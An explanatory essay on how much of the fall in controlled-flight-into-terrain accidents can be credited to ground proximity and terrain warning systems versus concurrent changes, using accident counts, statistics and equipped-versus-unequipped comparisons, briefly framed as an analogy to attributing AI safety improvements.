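# Crediting the fall in aviation accidents to terrain warning and other technologies, and the same problem in AI safety

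## Terrain collisions, the warning systems and what else changed

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is an accident in which a crew in control of a working aircraft flies it into the ground, water or an obstacle without realising the danger in time. More than 9,000 people died this way between the start of commercial jet service and the mid-1990s, according to the *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Education and Training Aid*, a manual for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. From the mid-1970s, such accidents became much rarer among large American airliners. Much of the credit went to a cockpit alarm, the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), and later to its successor, the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS). Radar, airport equipment, procedures and training changed in the same years, so evidence is needed to establish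 how much of the decline the alarm caused. AI developers now face a similar difficulty. Newer models misbehave less on some tests, and developers credit particular techniques, but much else about the models has changed between releases.

The accident most closely tied to the American GPWS requirement was the crash of Trans World Airlines Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The Boeing 727, bound for Washington National Airport, diverted to Dulles because of high crosswinds and struck the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles. All 92 people aboard died.

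The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, traced the descent in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The aircraft was at 7,000 feet and 44 miles from the airport when the controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The crew's chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet on a route leading to Round Hill, a waypoint still ahead of them. The captain noticed the figure but decided it did not apply because the flight was not on that route. The limit was missing from the chart's side view of the descent, where a pilot might have looked for it. The controller noticed an altitude of 2,000 feet on the radar display and called the crew to check it, but the aircraft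 had already hit the mountain.

A warning horn did sound in the cockpit at 500 feet above the ground, seven seconds before impact, and again at 100 feet, one second before impact. The horn was linked to the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface below. The NTSB concluded that the crew apparently had too little time to act on either warning.

### How the warnings work

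Flight 514 had no GPWS, only a radio altimeter with a horn that sounded at fixed heights. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a later study of the accident, explains that GPWS uses the radio altimeter's measurements to calculate whether the height above the ground is shrinking and how fast. Its computer sets off a spoken warning when the closing rate passes a threshold.

Flight 514 shows why the rate matters. The aircraft's recorded altitude above sea level stayed at about 1,750 feet until impact. But the hillside was rising underneath, so the gap to the ground shrank by 400 feet in the six seconds between the two horns, or roughly 4,000 feet a minute. A pilot watching only the rate of descent would have seen little wrong.

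Several conditions trigger GPWS, including closing on terrain, sinking too fast, losing height after take-off, flying too low without the wheels and flaps set for landing, and dropping below the electronic glide path to the runway. The original American requirement did not include the glide path warning. The NTSB (1975) asked the FAA that February to add it, saying that more than half of the major airline accidents of the previous five years had happened during the approach, many of them well below the glide path.

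GPWS can give little or no warning of steep ground because its radio altimeter points down, so the computer can only extrapolate from ground the aircraft has already crossed. For an aircraft in level flight at speed *v*, at height *h* above ground that rises with gradient *g*, the time left before impact is *h* / (*v* × *g*). At 240 knots, about the speed of Flight 514, an aircraft covers about 405 feet a second. From a height of 1,200 feet, it has about 30 seconds if the slope is one in ten and about six if it is one in two. A cliff is the extreme case, because the height reading barely changes until the aircraft reaches it. The first GPWS model, the Mark I, gave as little as five seconds' warning, and none where the impact point lay on a relatively steep slope.

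The other gap is during landing. Every normal landing brings an aircraft down to the ground, so GPWS uses the position of the wheels and flaps to tell a landing from a mistake. Once the crew has set both for landing, the terrain-closure alarm no longer protects them. An aircraft that descends steadily in landing configuration may get no warning that it will reach the ground several miles short of the runway.

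Later models narrowed some of these gaps. By the mid-1990s, according to the FAA and Flight Safety Foundation, GPWS could give nearly 30 seconds of warning. They cite a Boeing 707 that hit a mountain on Santa Maria in the Azores in February 1989 after a Mark I gave 6.5 seconds of warning; the newer models would have given 27.5. The devices called "GPWS" therefore differed considerably in quality, which matters when measuring their effect over two decades.

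The crash of American Airlines Flight 965 on 20 December 1995 exposed the remaining weakness. The crew of the Boeing 757 lost track of their position during a hurried night descent towards Cali, Colombia, according to SKYbrary's *B752, vicinity Cali Colombia, 1995*. Four of the 163 people aboard survived. The aircraft had a working GPWS and a moving-map display, and *Landmark Accidents*, from the American aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, describes the crew as superbly trained and familiar with the route. The alarm sounded about 12 seconds before impact, according to Aero Corner's *American Airlines Flight 965*. The pilots pulled up at once but did not retract the speed brakes, which are wing panels that help an aircraft descend but hold back a climb.

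Whether GPWS warned too late at Cali depends partly on the speed brakes. According to an encyclopaedia article, *American Airlines Flight 965*, investigators estimated that if the crew had retracted them one second after starting the climb, the aircraft could have passed about 150 feet above the point where it hit, still climbing, and might well have cleared the trees on the summit. The figure is approximate because the investigators could not replay the flight exactly in a simulator. Simmon (1998), in *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned*, counted 27 errors behind the crash. A longer warning would have given the crew more margin for all of these errors.

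TAWS gives a longer warning by comparing the aircraft's position, usually determined by satellite, and its altitude with a stored map of the world's terrain. A computer projects the flight path over the map and raises the alarm if high ground lies ahead, whatever the radio altimeter reads. The system keeps working in landing configuration, and many installations show the surrounding terrain on a screen, so the crew may spot the danger before the alarm sounds. Learmount, writing in *Flight International*, put the warning time at about a minute, compared with 15 seconds for ordinary GPWS, and reported the belief that the enhanced system could have saved Flight 965. However, TAWS depends on the map and the position being correct.

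### The mandates

Some airlines fitted GPWS before any rule required it. A few manufacturers and carriers recommended it in 1973, and by 1974 it was standard on most new airliners. The FAA proposed requiring it on 12 September 1974, eleven weeks before Flight 514 crashed. The crash hastened the final rule, which the FAA issued on 18 December.

That rule, the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, covered large turbine-powered airliners, both jets and turboprops, and set a deadline of 1 December 1975. The equipment had to work at any height below 2,500 feet, start without any action by the crew, and keep sounding until the danger had passed. The FAA was not fully convinced that airlines needed it. The agency held that existing instruments and procedures kept aircraft safely clear of terrain as long as crews were properly disciplined, but conceded that accidents had still happened and that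 a warning system might have prevented them. Technical problems then pushed the deadline back, and the major airlines did not all comply until the end of 1976, according to the official chronology reproduced in aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History*. A study that compares accidents before and after GPWS therefore has no single date that separates the two periods.

FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) describes how later rules covered smaller aircraft. In 1978 the agency extended the requirement to smaller jets with ten or more passenger seats, though their operators could choose a simpler device that called out altitudes. It left out smaller turboprops because most experts thought them responsive enough to escape trouble. Accident studies later contradicted that view, and in 1992 the FAA required GPWS on all turbine aircraft with ten or more seats, including turboprops. The 2000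 rule required TAWS on turbine aircraft with six or more seats, with exceptions for work such as parachuting and crop spraying. The FAA based the rule on the Cali crash, among others, and on two reconstructions of past accidents by the government's Volpe Center. Operators of existing aircraft had until 29 March 2005 to comply.

Abroad, the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority tested GPWS against data from real airline flights and made it compulsory in 1975. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for member states, adopted a GPWS standard in 1979.

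### What changed alongside

The FAA responded to the loss of Flight 514 with several measures at once. Besides requiring GPWS, it told controllers to state altitude restrictions when they cleared aircraft for this kind of approach, rewrote the rules on pilots' responsibilities after such a clearance, and set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. It set up the reporting system because a United Airlines crew had made the same premature descent towards Dulles in October 1974 and landed safely, but nobody had passed United's warning to its own pilots on to TWA's.

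The FAA also added an alarm, minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW), to its radar computers. The computer compares the altitude reported by an aircraft's transponder with the minimum for that area, and alerts the controller when the aircraft is below the minimum or about to go below it. The controller must then radio the crew, which adds a delay, but MSAW needs no terrain sensor in the aircraft and covers some cases that GPWS misses. The FAA and Flight Safety Foundation reprint an account of one such case from a 1986 airline magazine. A crew followed a false radio glide path down to about 50 feet above the sea, seven miles short of the runway. The terrain alarm did not sound because the wheels and flaps were set for landing, and the glide path alarm was relying on the same false signal. MSAW alerted a radar controller, the airport tower called the crew, and they climbed.

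MSAW arrived at almost the same time as GPWS. FAA World (1976), the agency's magazine, announced that MSAW installation was starting that January and that every site with the ARTS III radar system would have it by November. Airlines were finishing their GPWS installations in the same months.

A second burst of activity came in the 1990s, when the Flight Safety Foundation formed an international CFIT task force. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) dates the task force to 1992, but its own training aid gives 1993. More than 150 representatives of airlines, manufacturers and other bodies took part, aiming to halve CFIT accidents in five years. In the training aid, they asked airlines for at least half an hour of classroom teaching and up to five minutes in each of two simulator sessions. The aid came out as the first TAWS units were entering service, and AOPA's *Breaking the Chain* lists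 training among the reasons not to credit TAWS with all of the improvement that followed.

The table lists the main changes. Where no starting date is recorded, it gives a date by which the practice or equipment was in use or recommended.

| Change | Date | How it could reduce CFIT | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar coverage | Expanded during the 1970s | Controllers can spot an aircraft that has strayed towards high ground | FAA and Flight Safety Foundation |
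| MSAW | 1976 | Controllers learn that an aircraft is too low and tell the crew | FAA World |
| Approach clearances | Soon after December 1974 | Crews hear the lowest safe altitude along with permission to approach | NTSB |
| Approach charts | After 1974; terrain in colour by the mid-1990s | Crews can see minimum altitudes and high ground at a glance | FAA |
| Confidential incident reports | Soon after December 1974 | One crew's near miss can warn other airlines | FAA |
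| Approach lighting and glide path aids | Added during the 1970s and 1980s | Lights or radio beams show pilots whether they are too low | FAA and Flight Safety Foundation |
| Map displays and flight computers | In airliners by 1983 | Crews can compare their position with the intended route | FAA and Flight Safety Foundation |
| Crew resource management (training pilots to share information and challenge one another) | In use by 1995 | One pilot catches the other's error | FAA |
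| CFIT task force | 1992 | Airlines receive a risk checklist and common advice on equipment and procedures | Young |
| CFIT training aid and simulator practice | 1996 | Crews learn the traps and rehearse an immediate climb when the alarm sounds | FAA and Flight Safety Foundation |
| Stabilised approaches (steady speed and descent on a slope of about three degrees, or else a climb away) | Recommended by 1996 | Crews avoid steep, hurried descents and have attention to spare for altitude | FAA and Flight Safety Foundation |
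| Flight data monitoring | Recommended by 1996 | Airlines find risky approaches in recorded data before one ends in a crash | FAA and Flight Safety Foundation |
| Satellite navigation | In TAWS from the mid-1990s | Crews and warning computers have an accurate position | AOPA |

Most of these measures act before a cockpit alarm would be needed. A clear chart or a well-worded clearance keeps the aircraft high enough that GPWS has nothing to detect. Simulator practice works partly through the alarm, because a crew that has rehearsed the climb makes better use of the same 12 seconds. Satellite navigation helps the crew stay on course and also provides data to TAWS. A safe flight may therefore result from two measures working together, in which case the credit cannot be assigned to one alone.

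Crash locations give weak evidence that one of the other measures helped. Of 75 CFIT accidents and incidents from 1972 to 1977, the FAA and Flight Safety Foundation place 25 more than eight nautical miles from the runway and most of the rest very close to it. From 1986 to 1990, the distances were spread fairly evenly. The two organizations suggest better lighting and radio guidance at airports as a possible reason. GPWS protects least against terrain when an aircraft's wheels and flaps are down, as they are that close to the runway, which supports this explanation. However, the glide path alarm in later GPWS models could have had the same effect.

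### Three claims about credit

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing, such as the warning system, had been absent and everything else had been the same. Flight 514 had no GPWS, so its counterfactual is what would have happened with one. The FAA reports that, in the NTSB's opinion, GPWS would have changed the outcome. But it was one of several things that could have saved the flight. Two of the five NTSB members dissented from the finding on the cause and argued that the crash would probably not have happened if the controller had stated an altitude restriction. They were more certain that the captain could have prevented it by keeping to the minimum altitude on the chart or by asking what the clearance meant. By 1977, a flight in the same position would have had a better clearance, an alarm in the cockpit and another on the controller's screen, and a safe landing could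 have been credited to any of the three.

A confounder is something else that changed along with the technology and could itself explain the result. MSAW is an example, because it reached American radar rooms as GPWS reached American cockpits, so either system could explain a drop in accidents from 1976. Analysts can try to separate the two effects by looking outside the United States, where airlines also adopted GPWS but MSAW was not widely available.

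People who credit GPWS may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next. The weakest is that the device can prevent accidents. Engineering, together with tests of whether crews can climb away in the time the alarm gives them, can largely establish this. A stronger claim is that it did prevent some. Showing this requires real flights on which the alarm sounded, the crew had not otherwise noticed the danger, and the aircraft would have hit something had they carried on. The strongest claim is that the device accounts for most of the fall in accidents. Even a long list of flights saved by the alarm would not settle this, because the list has to be compared with all the accidents that other measures prevented, and a flight that never came near a mountain leaves no record of what kept it away.

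Informed writers disagree on this last claim, or at least emphasize different causes. The FAA and Flight Safety Foundation call GPWS "a major reason" for the American decline after 1975, but also credit radar, MSAW, lighting and landing aids. For the two decades after 1997, Young puts electronic cockpit displays and better navigation ahead of warning systems. The FAA describes the GPWS requirement as the most significant result of the Flight 514 crash, but attributes the rarity of such accidents to combined progress in equipment, charts, procedures and communication.

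Part of the disagreement may come from how GPWS's share of the fall is calculated. Suppose, with invented figures, that CFIT accidents ran at ten per million flights, that the other measures together would have halved them, and that GPWS prevents four in five of whatever remains. With everything in place, the rate falls by nine, to one per million. Without GPWS it would be five, so the device accounts for four-ninths of the fall. But if GPWS were added to the old system without the other measures, the rate would drop from ten to two, and the device would seem to account for eight-ninths. GPWS is equally effective in both calculations but accounts for most of the fall only in the second. The counterfactual defined above, which removes the device and keeps all else the same, corresponds to the first.

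## Accident counts before and after the equipment was required

If GPWS prevented many terrain collisions, the number of these collisions should have dropped once airlines installed it. Porter and Loomis (1981) reported such a drop in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*. Working at Battelle Columbus Laboratories under a NASA contract, they counted accidents in which the crew of an air carrier aircraft unknowingly flew into terrain, in the United States or with a US carrier. They found 17 from 1971 to 1975 and two from 1976 to 1980. In one of the two, a GPWS alarm sounded and the crew ignored it. Porter and Loomis put the probability that the drop was a coincidence at less than seven in a million.

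The figures came from a separate paper that the pair presented at an aviation psychology symposium in April 1981. A journal article with the same title, *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982), concluded that GPWS and MSAW "have dramatically reduced accidents". Both publications credit the cockpit alarm and the radar alarm together, and a count of accidents cannot separate their effects.

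### Testing for chance

Porter and Loomis say only that they used a standard statistical test, but their figure is easy to reproduce with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of accidents in a five-year period if accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate. The probability of exactly *k* accidents when the average is *m* is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. With an average of 17, the probability of zero, one or two accidents is e^(−17) × (1 + 17 + 144.5), or about 6.7 in a million.

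This calculation treats 17 as the true average for the years before GPWS, but luck affected that count as well as the later count of two. One can allow for this by taking the total of 19 accidents as given and calculating how often they would divide so unevenly if each were equally likely to fall in either period. This is the chance of getting two heads or fewer in 19 coin tosses, which is (1 + 19 + 171) / 2^19, or about 3.6 in 10,000. That is about 50 times the published figure, though still very unlikely.

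The recalculation assumes that airlines made as many flights in the second period as in the first. If they had made a fifth fewer in the second, the probability would still be only about 1.8 in 1,000.

It is much clearer that accidents fell than by how much. The count dropped by 88%, from 17 to two, but with numbers this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 99%. GPWS and the changes that came with it may have reduced the risk by only half or almost eliminated it.

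Both calculations show that chance is a poor explanation for the fall in accidents, but neither identifies the cause. Someone who credited the fall to MSAW or to the new rules on approach clearances would do the same arithmetic.

Because airlines fitted GPWS gradually, each period also mixes aircraft with and without it. If GPWS works, this mixing makes it look less effective than it is. Five-year totals also hide when the accidents happened, which is a more serious problem. If most of the 17 accidents happened by 1973 and the number was already falling in 1975, the decline began before most of the fleet had the alarm. If accidents instead continued at the same pace until the end of 1975 and then almost stopped, the case for crediting the 1976 measures is much stronger. Annual counts would distinguish these cases, and counts from the 1960s would show whether 17 was a normal number.

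### A rule made after a bad run

Accident counts tend to return to more ordinary levels after an unusually bad period, whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Regulators tend to act after a run of accidents, when counts are most likely to fall anyway.

The GPWS rule fits this pattern. Porter and Loomis describe "a dramatic series" of fatal CFIT accidents in the early 1970s. AOPA's *CFIT Avoidance Strategies* traces the rule to the publicity that followed them, and calls a crash in the Florida Everglades the prime justification. That was Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which descended into the swamp in December 1972 while its crew worked on a landing gear problem, unaware that the autopilot had disconnected. Flight 401 and Flight 514 both crashed in the first of the two periods, whichever of them influenced the FAA more.

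One rough correction is to leave out the two crashes that prompted the rule. The comparison is then 15 against two, and the coin-tossing calculation gives a probability of about 1.2 in 1,000.

The true average may also have been lower than 17. If it was ten accidents every five years, a count of 17 or more would occur in about one five-year period in 37. Regression to the mean would then explain seven of the 15 fewer accidents, and something else would have to explain the other eight. A count of two or fewer would still have only a one-in-360 chance. To raise that chance to one in 20, the average would have to be about 6.3, but then a count of 17 or more would occur only about three times in 10,000. Bad luck in the early 1970s could therefore explain a good part of the fall, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

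Evidence from other countries is harder to interpret. ICAO required GPWS only on large aircraft certificated from July 1979 and recommended it for older ones. Writing after that date, the UK Civil Aviation Authority still ranked controlled flight into the ground as the largest cause of the accidents it tabulated, with more than 2,000 deaths, and recalled the hope that GPWS would reduce such accidents. They could have persisted because GPWS was fitted inconsistently, or because crews elsewhere lacked the radar coverage and MSAW that American crews had.

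*Did Technology Improve Safety?*, another before-and-after study, has the same problem. It found that CFIT accidents increased as aviation grew and that the situation improved after GPWS became compulsory. The improvement was considerable in developed countries, but CFIT remained a major problem in developing ones. Countries that could afford GPWS could usually also afford radar, landing aids and simulators, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPWS.

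### Headline claims for later decades

Industry sources quote several much larger or longer-running declines. Two come from Honeywell, which makes GPWS and EGPWS. Frank Daly, one of its divisional presidents, told Flight Daily News that CFIT in air transport had fallen to less than one-fifth of its previous levels since the first GPWS in 1971 and EGPWS in 1996. Daly added that without the two devices there would be far more than 25 to 30 CFIT accidents a year, because traffic had grown so much. Growth in traffic supports this claim only if the risk per flight would have stayed high without the devices, and better charts, radar and training could also have reduced that risk.

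Don Bateman, Honeywell's chief engineer for EGPWS, gave Flight International a larger figure. He said the risk had fallen by a factor of 100 among North American and western European airlines, to one accident in 93 million flights, while remaining "stagnant" at one in 16 million in much of the rest of the world. He named no baseline year, but a hundredfold fall implies a starting rate of about one in 930,000. That is 17 times the rate he gave for the other regions, where few airlines had added EGPWS to their older aircraft. Unless Western airlines once had a far worse record than everyone else, the other regions must have improved a great deal before they stagnated, and mostly without EGPWS. The sixfold gap between the two groups is a better guide to what EGPWS might have added, but it also includes the effect of every other difference between them. Analysts quoted in the same article credited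 a combination of factors, including more reliable engines, better cockpits, crew training and flight data monitoring.

The most widely repeated figure, a sevenfold fall, comes from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2017*, which covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats. Each year's figure is a moving average over the decade ending in that year. Airbus called the wide adoption of TAWS "a key element" in the fall and said the share of flights by aircraft with TAWS had grown from 68% to 99% since 1998.

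Those percentages probably do not measure TAWS. The first units entered service only in the mid-1990s, so 68% of flights by 1998 is hard to believe. In the same edition, third- and fourth-generation jets, designs introduced since 1980, made 34.4 million of the 34.6 million flights in 2017, which is also 99%. Airbus seems to have counted flights by these newer designs, which also brought electronic displays and flight management computers. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) repeats the rise from 68% to 99%, but for a different 20-year period and for aircraft with both TAWS and flight management systems. The percentages therefore cannot show that CFIT fell as TAWS spread.

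Other organizations also cite the factor of seven but credit different causes. ICAO's *Aviation Safety* credits the third generation of aircraft, including its displays and navigation systems as well as its warnings. Young, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, uses the figure to say of the foundation's own CFIT task force that "the effort paid off". A figure for two decades cannot show whether the task force met its five-year target, let alone whether its checklists and training caused the fall in accidents.

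NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, says TAWS "has driven" a 98% reduction in airline CFIT over the past two decades. It gives no source for the figure and mentions no other cause.

| Claimed fall | Claimant | Baseline | Population | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To less than one-fifth | Honeywell, in Flight Daily News | "Previous levels", apparently before 1971 | Air transport | Makes GPWS and EGPWS |
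| Factor of 100 | Honeywell, in Flight International | Not stated | North American and western European airlines | Makes GPWS and EGPWS |
| Factor of 7 | Airbus | 1998 | Western-built jets with more than 40 seats | Sells new jets with the technology |
| Factor of 7, repeated | ICAO | 1998 | As Airbus | Sets the international GPWS standard |
| Factor of 7, repeated | Young | 1997 | As Airbus | Writes for the foundation that formed the task force |
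| 98% | NBAA | Two decades earlier | Airlines | Wants business pilots to respond to TAWS |
| 94% | Airbus | 2005 | Western-built jets with more than 40 seats | Sells new jets with the technology |

The claimed reductions range from just over 80% to 99%, a wide gap, since the lowest would leave about a fifth of the original risk and the highest a hundredth. The claims cover different aircraft and different years, so they neither confirm nor contradict one another. Everyone making them has a stake in the matter, although that does not make the underlying counts wrong.

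### How rare these accidents are now

According to Airbus, the source of the table's last and most recent row, the fatal CFIT rate fell by 94%, to about 0.007 per million flights, or one accident in roughly 140 million. Because the rates are moving averages, this compares 1996–2005, when airlines were fitting TAWS, with 2016–2025. Fourth-generation jets, which made 59% of flights in 2025, had no CFIT accident that killed anyone or destroyed the aircraft in the past decade.

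Rates this low depend on very few accidents. Airlines made around 300 million flights in these jets over the decade, so 0.007 per million means about two accidents. One more accident would have made the fall 92%, and one fewer would have made it 97%. The difference between Airbus's 94% and NBAA's 98% may be due to a single crash.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. One was a controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), six were losses of control in flight, and six were runway excursions or other failed landings and take-offs, which Boeing groups together. The count covers jets above 60,000 pounds and excludes those built in China and the former Soviet Union.

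Most of the CFIT accidents that still happen involve aircraft other than large Western-built jets, so a decline measured only on modern airliners leaves them out. Mexico Business News' *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025* reports one CFIT accident in commercial aviation that year, which caused more than a tenth of all deaths. Boeing's list for 2025 contains no CFIT accident, so the aircraft was presumably of a type that Boeing excludes. NBAA counts 38 jets and turboprops lost or damaged in CFIT accidents from 2017 to 2025, with 114 people killed. For the decade to 2017, Young cites 42 fatal CFIT accidents and 892 deaths among all aircraft above 12,540 pounds. Airbus's rates at the end of that decade imply that fewer than a dozen of the 42 involved the jets it covers.

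The mix of airline accidents has changed. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), lists damage in flight and tail strikes as the most common types in Europe in 2025, and runway excursions as the most common in Latin America. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents that year. IATA's five-year average fatal accident rate fell over a decade from one per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million.

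### Accidents that terrain warning cannot prevent

Terrain warning does not help a crew that loses control of the aircraft or runs off the end of a runway, so those accidents can serve as a comparison. If they fell as far as CFIT accidents over the same years, general improvements in flying could explain both declines. If CFIT accidents fell further, the extra decline probably had a cause specific to CFIT.

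CFIT accidents fell further than loss-of-control accidents. In its 2018 edition, Airbus reported that loss-of-control accidents fell by a factor of two and CFIT accidents by a factor of seven. In the 2026 edition, it reported that the fatal accident rate fell by 72% for loss of control and 94% for CFIT.

Suppose general progress alone would have cut the CFIT accident rate by the same proportion as the loss-of-control rate fell. On the 2026 figures, out of every 100 CFIT accidents at the old rate, general progress would have left 28, but only six occurred. Measures specific to CFIT would then account for 22 of the 94 accidents avoided, or just under a quarter. The 2018 figures give about two-fifths. These measures include navigation displays and flight computers as well as TAWS, so TAWS alone would account for a smaller share.

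However, loss of control is an imperfect comparison, because a technology was introduced to prevent it too. Fourth-generation jets have computers that stop the pilot from exceeding safe limits of speed and attitude, and Airbus reports a loss-of-control rate 91% lower than in the third generation. If those computers caused much of the decline, general progress achieved less than 72%, and the measures specific to CFIT deserve more than a quarter of the credit. Runway excursions might be a better comparison for the earlier years, since the first technology to prevent them reached Airbus aircraft only in 2007. Only 18% of the fleet now has Airbus's system for preventing overruns.

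The choice of years also affects how the fall in CFIT compares with the fall in accidents as a whole. In the 2018 edition, Airbus wrote that the rate of all fatal accidents had fallen by a factor of around eight in 20 years, which would be slightly more than the factor of seven for CFIT. Elsewhere in the same edition, the fall since 1998 is about 95%, or a factor of 20, but that figure ends in 2017, a year with only one fatal accident, whereas the CFIT figure averages over a decade. Boeing compares whole decades and finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. General progress was substantial by any of these figures.

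Better flying may have been part of that progress. In *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) examined 558 accidents to US airlines from 1983 to 2002. An experienced commercial pilot read the NTSB's report on each one and coded any errors by the crew. Accidents involving pilot error fell 40%, from 14.2 per 10 million flights in 1983–87 to 8.5 in 1998–2002. The overall accident rate hardly changed, because more accidents happened while aircraft were parked or being pushed back from the gate.

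Some kinds of error declined much faster. Accidents involving poor decisions fell by 71%, those involving poor cooperation within the crew by 68%, and those in which the pilot mishandled wind or runway conditions by 78%. There was no trend in carelessness. Baker and colleagues suggest that crew resource management and better cockpit displays contributed. Some of the numbers are small. The 68% fall reflects a drop from about nine accidents to five while flights increased by about 70%. Still, terrain warning does not improve crew cooperation or a pilot's judgment of crosswinds, so these improvements must have had other causes. The improvements would also have kept some aircraft away from high ground.

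This evidence weakens the case for giving TAWS all the credit for the later decline, but it has less bearing on the 1970s because the study begins in 1983. A 70% drop over 15 years is about a third every five years, whereas CFIT accidents in the 1970s fell by at least half, and probably far more, from one five-year period to the next. Gradual gains in airmanship cannot explain that faster fall unless crews improved much faster in the 1970s than they did later. GPWS, MSAW and the new clearance rules are likelier causes because they all arrived quickly.

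## Comparisons between equipped and unequipped aircraft

Unlike before-and-after counts, comparing aircraft with and without GPWS over the same years helps separate the alarm's effect from that of other safety improvements. Better charts, radar and approach clearances help any aircraft that uses the airspace, so they should lower the accident rate of both groups. If the equipped aircraft still hit terrain less often per flight, the alarm becomes a likelier explanation. But the comparison requires knowing how many flights each group made (its exposure), and the groups must be otherwise alike.

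### A sample without flight counts

In *Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents*, Khatwa and Roelen (1997) of the Netherlands National Aerospace Laboratory examined 156 fatal accidents to commercial aircraft from 1988 to 1994. They could establish whether GPWS was on board for 108 of the aircraft. Of these, 81 (75%) did not have it, a proportion the researchers called disturbing.

Unequipped aircraft had three times as many accidents as equipped aircraft, but this implies that GPWS cuts the risk by two-thirds only if the two groups made equal numbers of flights. If equipped aircraft account for a share *a* of the accidents and a share *e* of the flights, the risk ratio (the risk with the system divided by the risk without it) is [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *e*) / *e*].

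In this sample *a* is 0.25, so the first factor is one-third. If equipped aircraft made 25% of flights, the ratio is 1 and GPWS made no difference. If they made 50%, the ratio is about 0.33. If they made 90%, it is about 0.04, a reduction of 96%. If they made 10%, it is 3, and aircraft with GPWS would seem to be in more danger than those without it.

Khatwa and Roelen meant to calculate the risk of each factor they studied, but could not get the necessary data on flights without accidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *An Analysis of Controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) Accidents of Commercial Operators 1988 through 1994* (1996), a fuller edition of their study, explains that traffic figures existed for major operators' scheduled flights, but that the researchers found none for nonscheduled flights, or for air taxis in several parts of the world.

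The other uncertainties in the 75% are smaller than exposure, which can move the risk ratio from 1 to 0.04. If all 48 aircraft with unknown equipment had carried GPWS, the unequipped share would be 52%, and if none had, it would be 83%. With 27 equipped aircraft out of the 108 whose equipment is known, the 95% confidence interval for the equipped share is about 18% to 34%, which at equal exposure gives a risk ratio between 0.2 and 0.5.

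The sample also mixes very different kinds of flying. It includes 36 accidents to major operators, 46 to regional airlines, 47 to air taxis and 27 to operators whose type is unknown. Of the 27 GPWS units, 22 were on major operators' aircraft, one on a regional aircraft and none on air taxis. So the 75% is largely due to small operators not carrying the device.

Flight counts alone would not have solved this problem. In an invented case where GPWS has no effect, airlines make nine million flights, all with GPWS, and have nine accidents. Air taxis make one million flights, all without it, and have 27 accidents because they fly lower and with a single pilot. Three-quarters of the accident aircraft lack GPWS, as in the real sample, and the risk ratio is 0.04, which would wrongly credit GPWS with a 96% reduction in risk.

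Looking only at major operators removes some of this distortion. At least 22 of their 36 accident aircraft, or 61%, had GPWS. The table shows what that would mean at different levels of exposure. It counts the other 14 aircraft as unequipped, which favours GPWS, because some of them may have had it without the records mentioning it.

| Share of flights made by equipped aircraft | Risk ratio, all operators (27 of 108 equipped) | Risk ratio, major operators (22 of 36 equipped) |
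|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

GPWS had been standard on new Boeing aircraft since 1974, so equipped aircraft probably made a large majority of the major operators' flights by 1988. If their share was between 75% and 95%, GPWS could have cut the risk by anywhere from half to more than nine-tenths. Most of these operators' airliners that crashed had GPWS, which on its own makes the device look ineffective.

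Of the 27 units, 21 were early Mark I and Mark II models. Later models gave longer warnings, but the early ones may also have been the most common in service, so a fair comparison would need the number of flights made with each. Some crews did not react to the alarm, which reduces the benefit of any model.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) reported a similar pattern in a more uniform group. It examined 26 fatal accidents from 1976 to early 1982, all involving passenger jets and turboprops large enough for ICAO to require or recommend GPWS. In 17 of them, the aircraft flew into high ground. Nine of these aircraft had no GPWS, two had a unit that the airline had disabled, four had a working one, and the equipment of the other two is unknown. In the remaining nine accidents, the aircraft came down on flat ground or water;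 three had GPWS and six did not. Of the 24 aircraft whose equipment is known, 17 (71%) had no working GPWS.

Because the sample included only large aircraft, air taxis are unlikely to explain the result, but the Civil Aviation Authority had no flight counts either. The airlines had switched off the two disabled units so that the aircraft would match others in the same fleet that lacked GPWS. An analyst working from installation records would have counted both aircraft as equipped and underestimated how effective GPWS was.

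### Who equips first

Airlines and regulators do not choose at random which aircraft get safety equipment. ICAO's first standard exempted older aircraft, so equipped aircraft tended to be newer. It also applied only to large aircraft on international flights. ICAO later lowered the minimum weight and dropped the exemption for older aircraft, effective at the end of 1998. But 71% of the aircraft in Khatwa and Roelen's sample would still have been exempt, because they were too light or flew domestic routes.

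The crews differed as well. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, captains in the sample averaged 10,378 hours of flying experience at major operators, 5,869 at regional airlines and 3,743 at air taxis, although the figure for major operators is based on only five captains. Where the reports gave the crew's size, major operators flew with at least two pilots. Most air taxis had no second pilot to catch a mistake.

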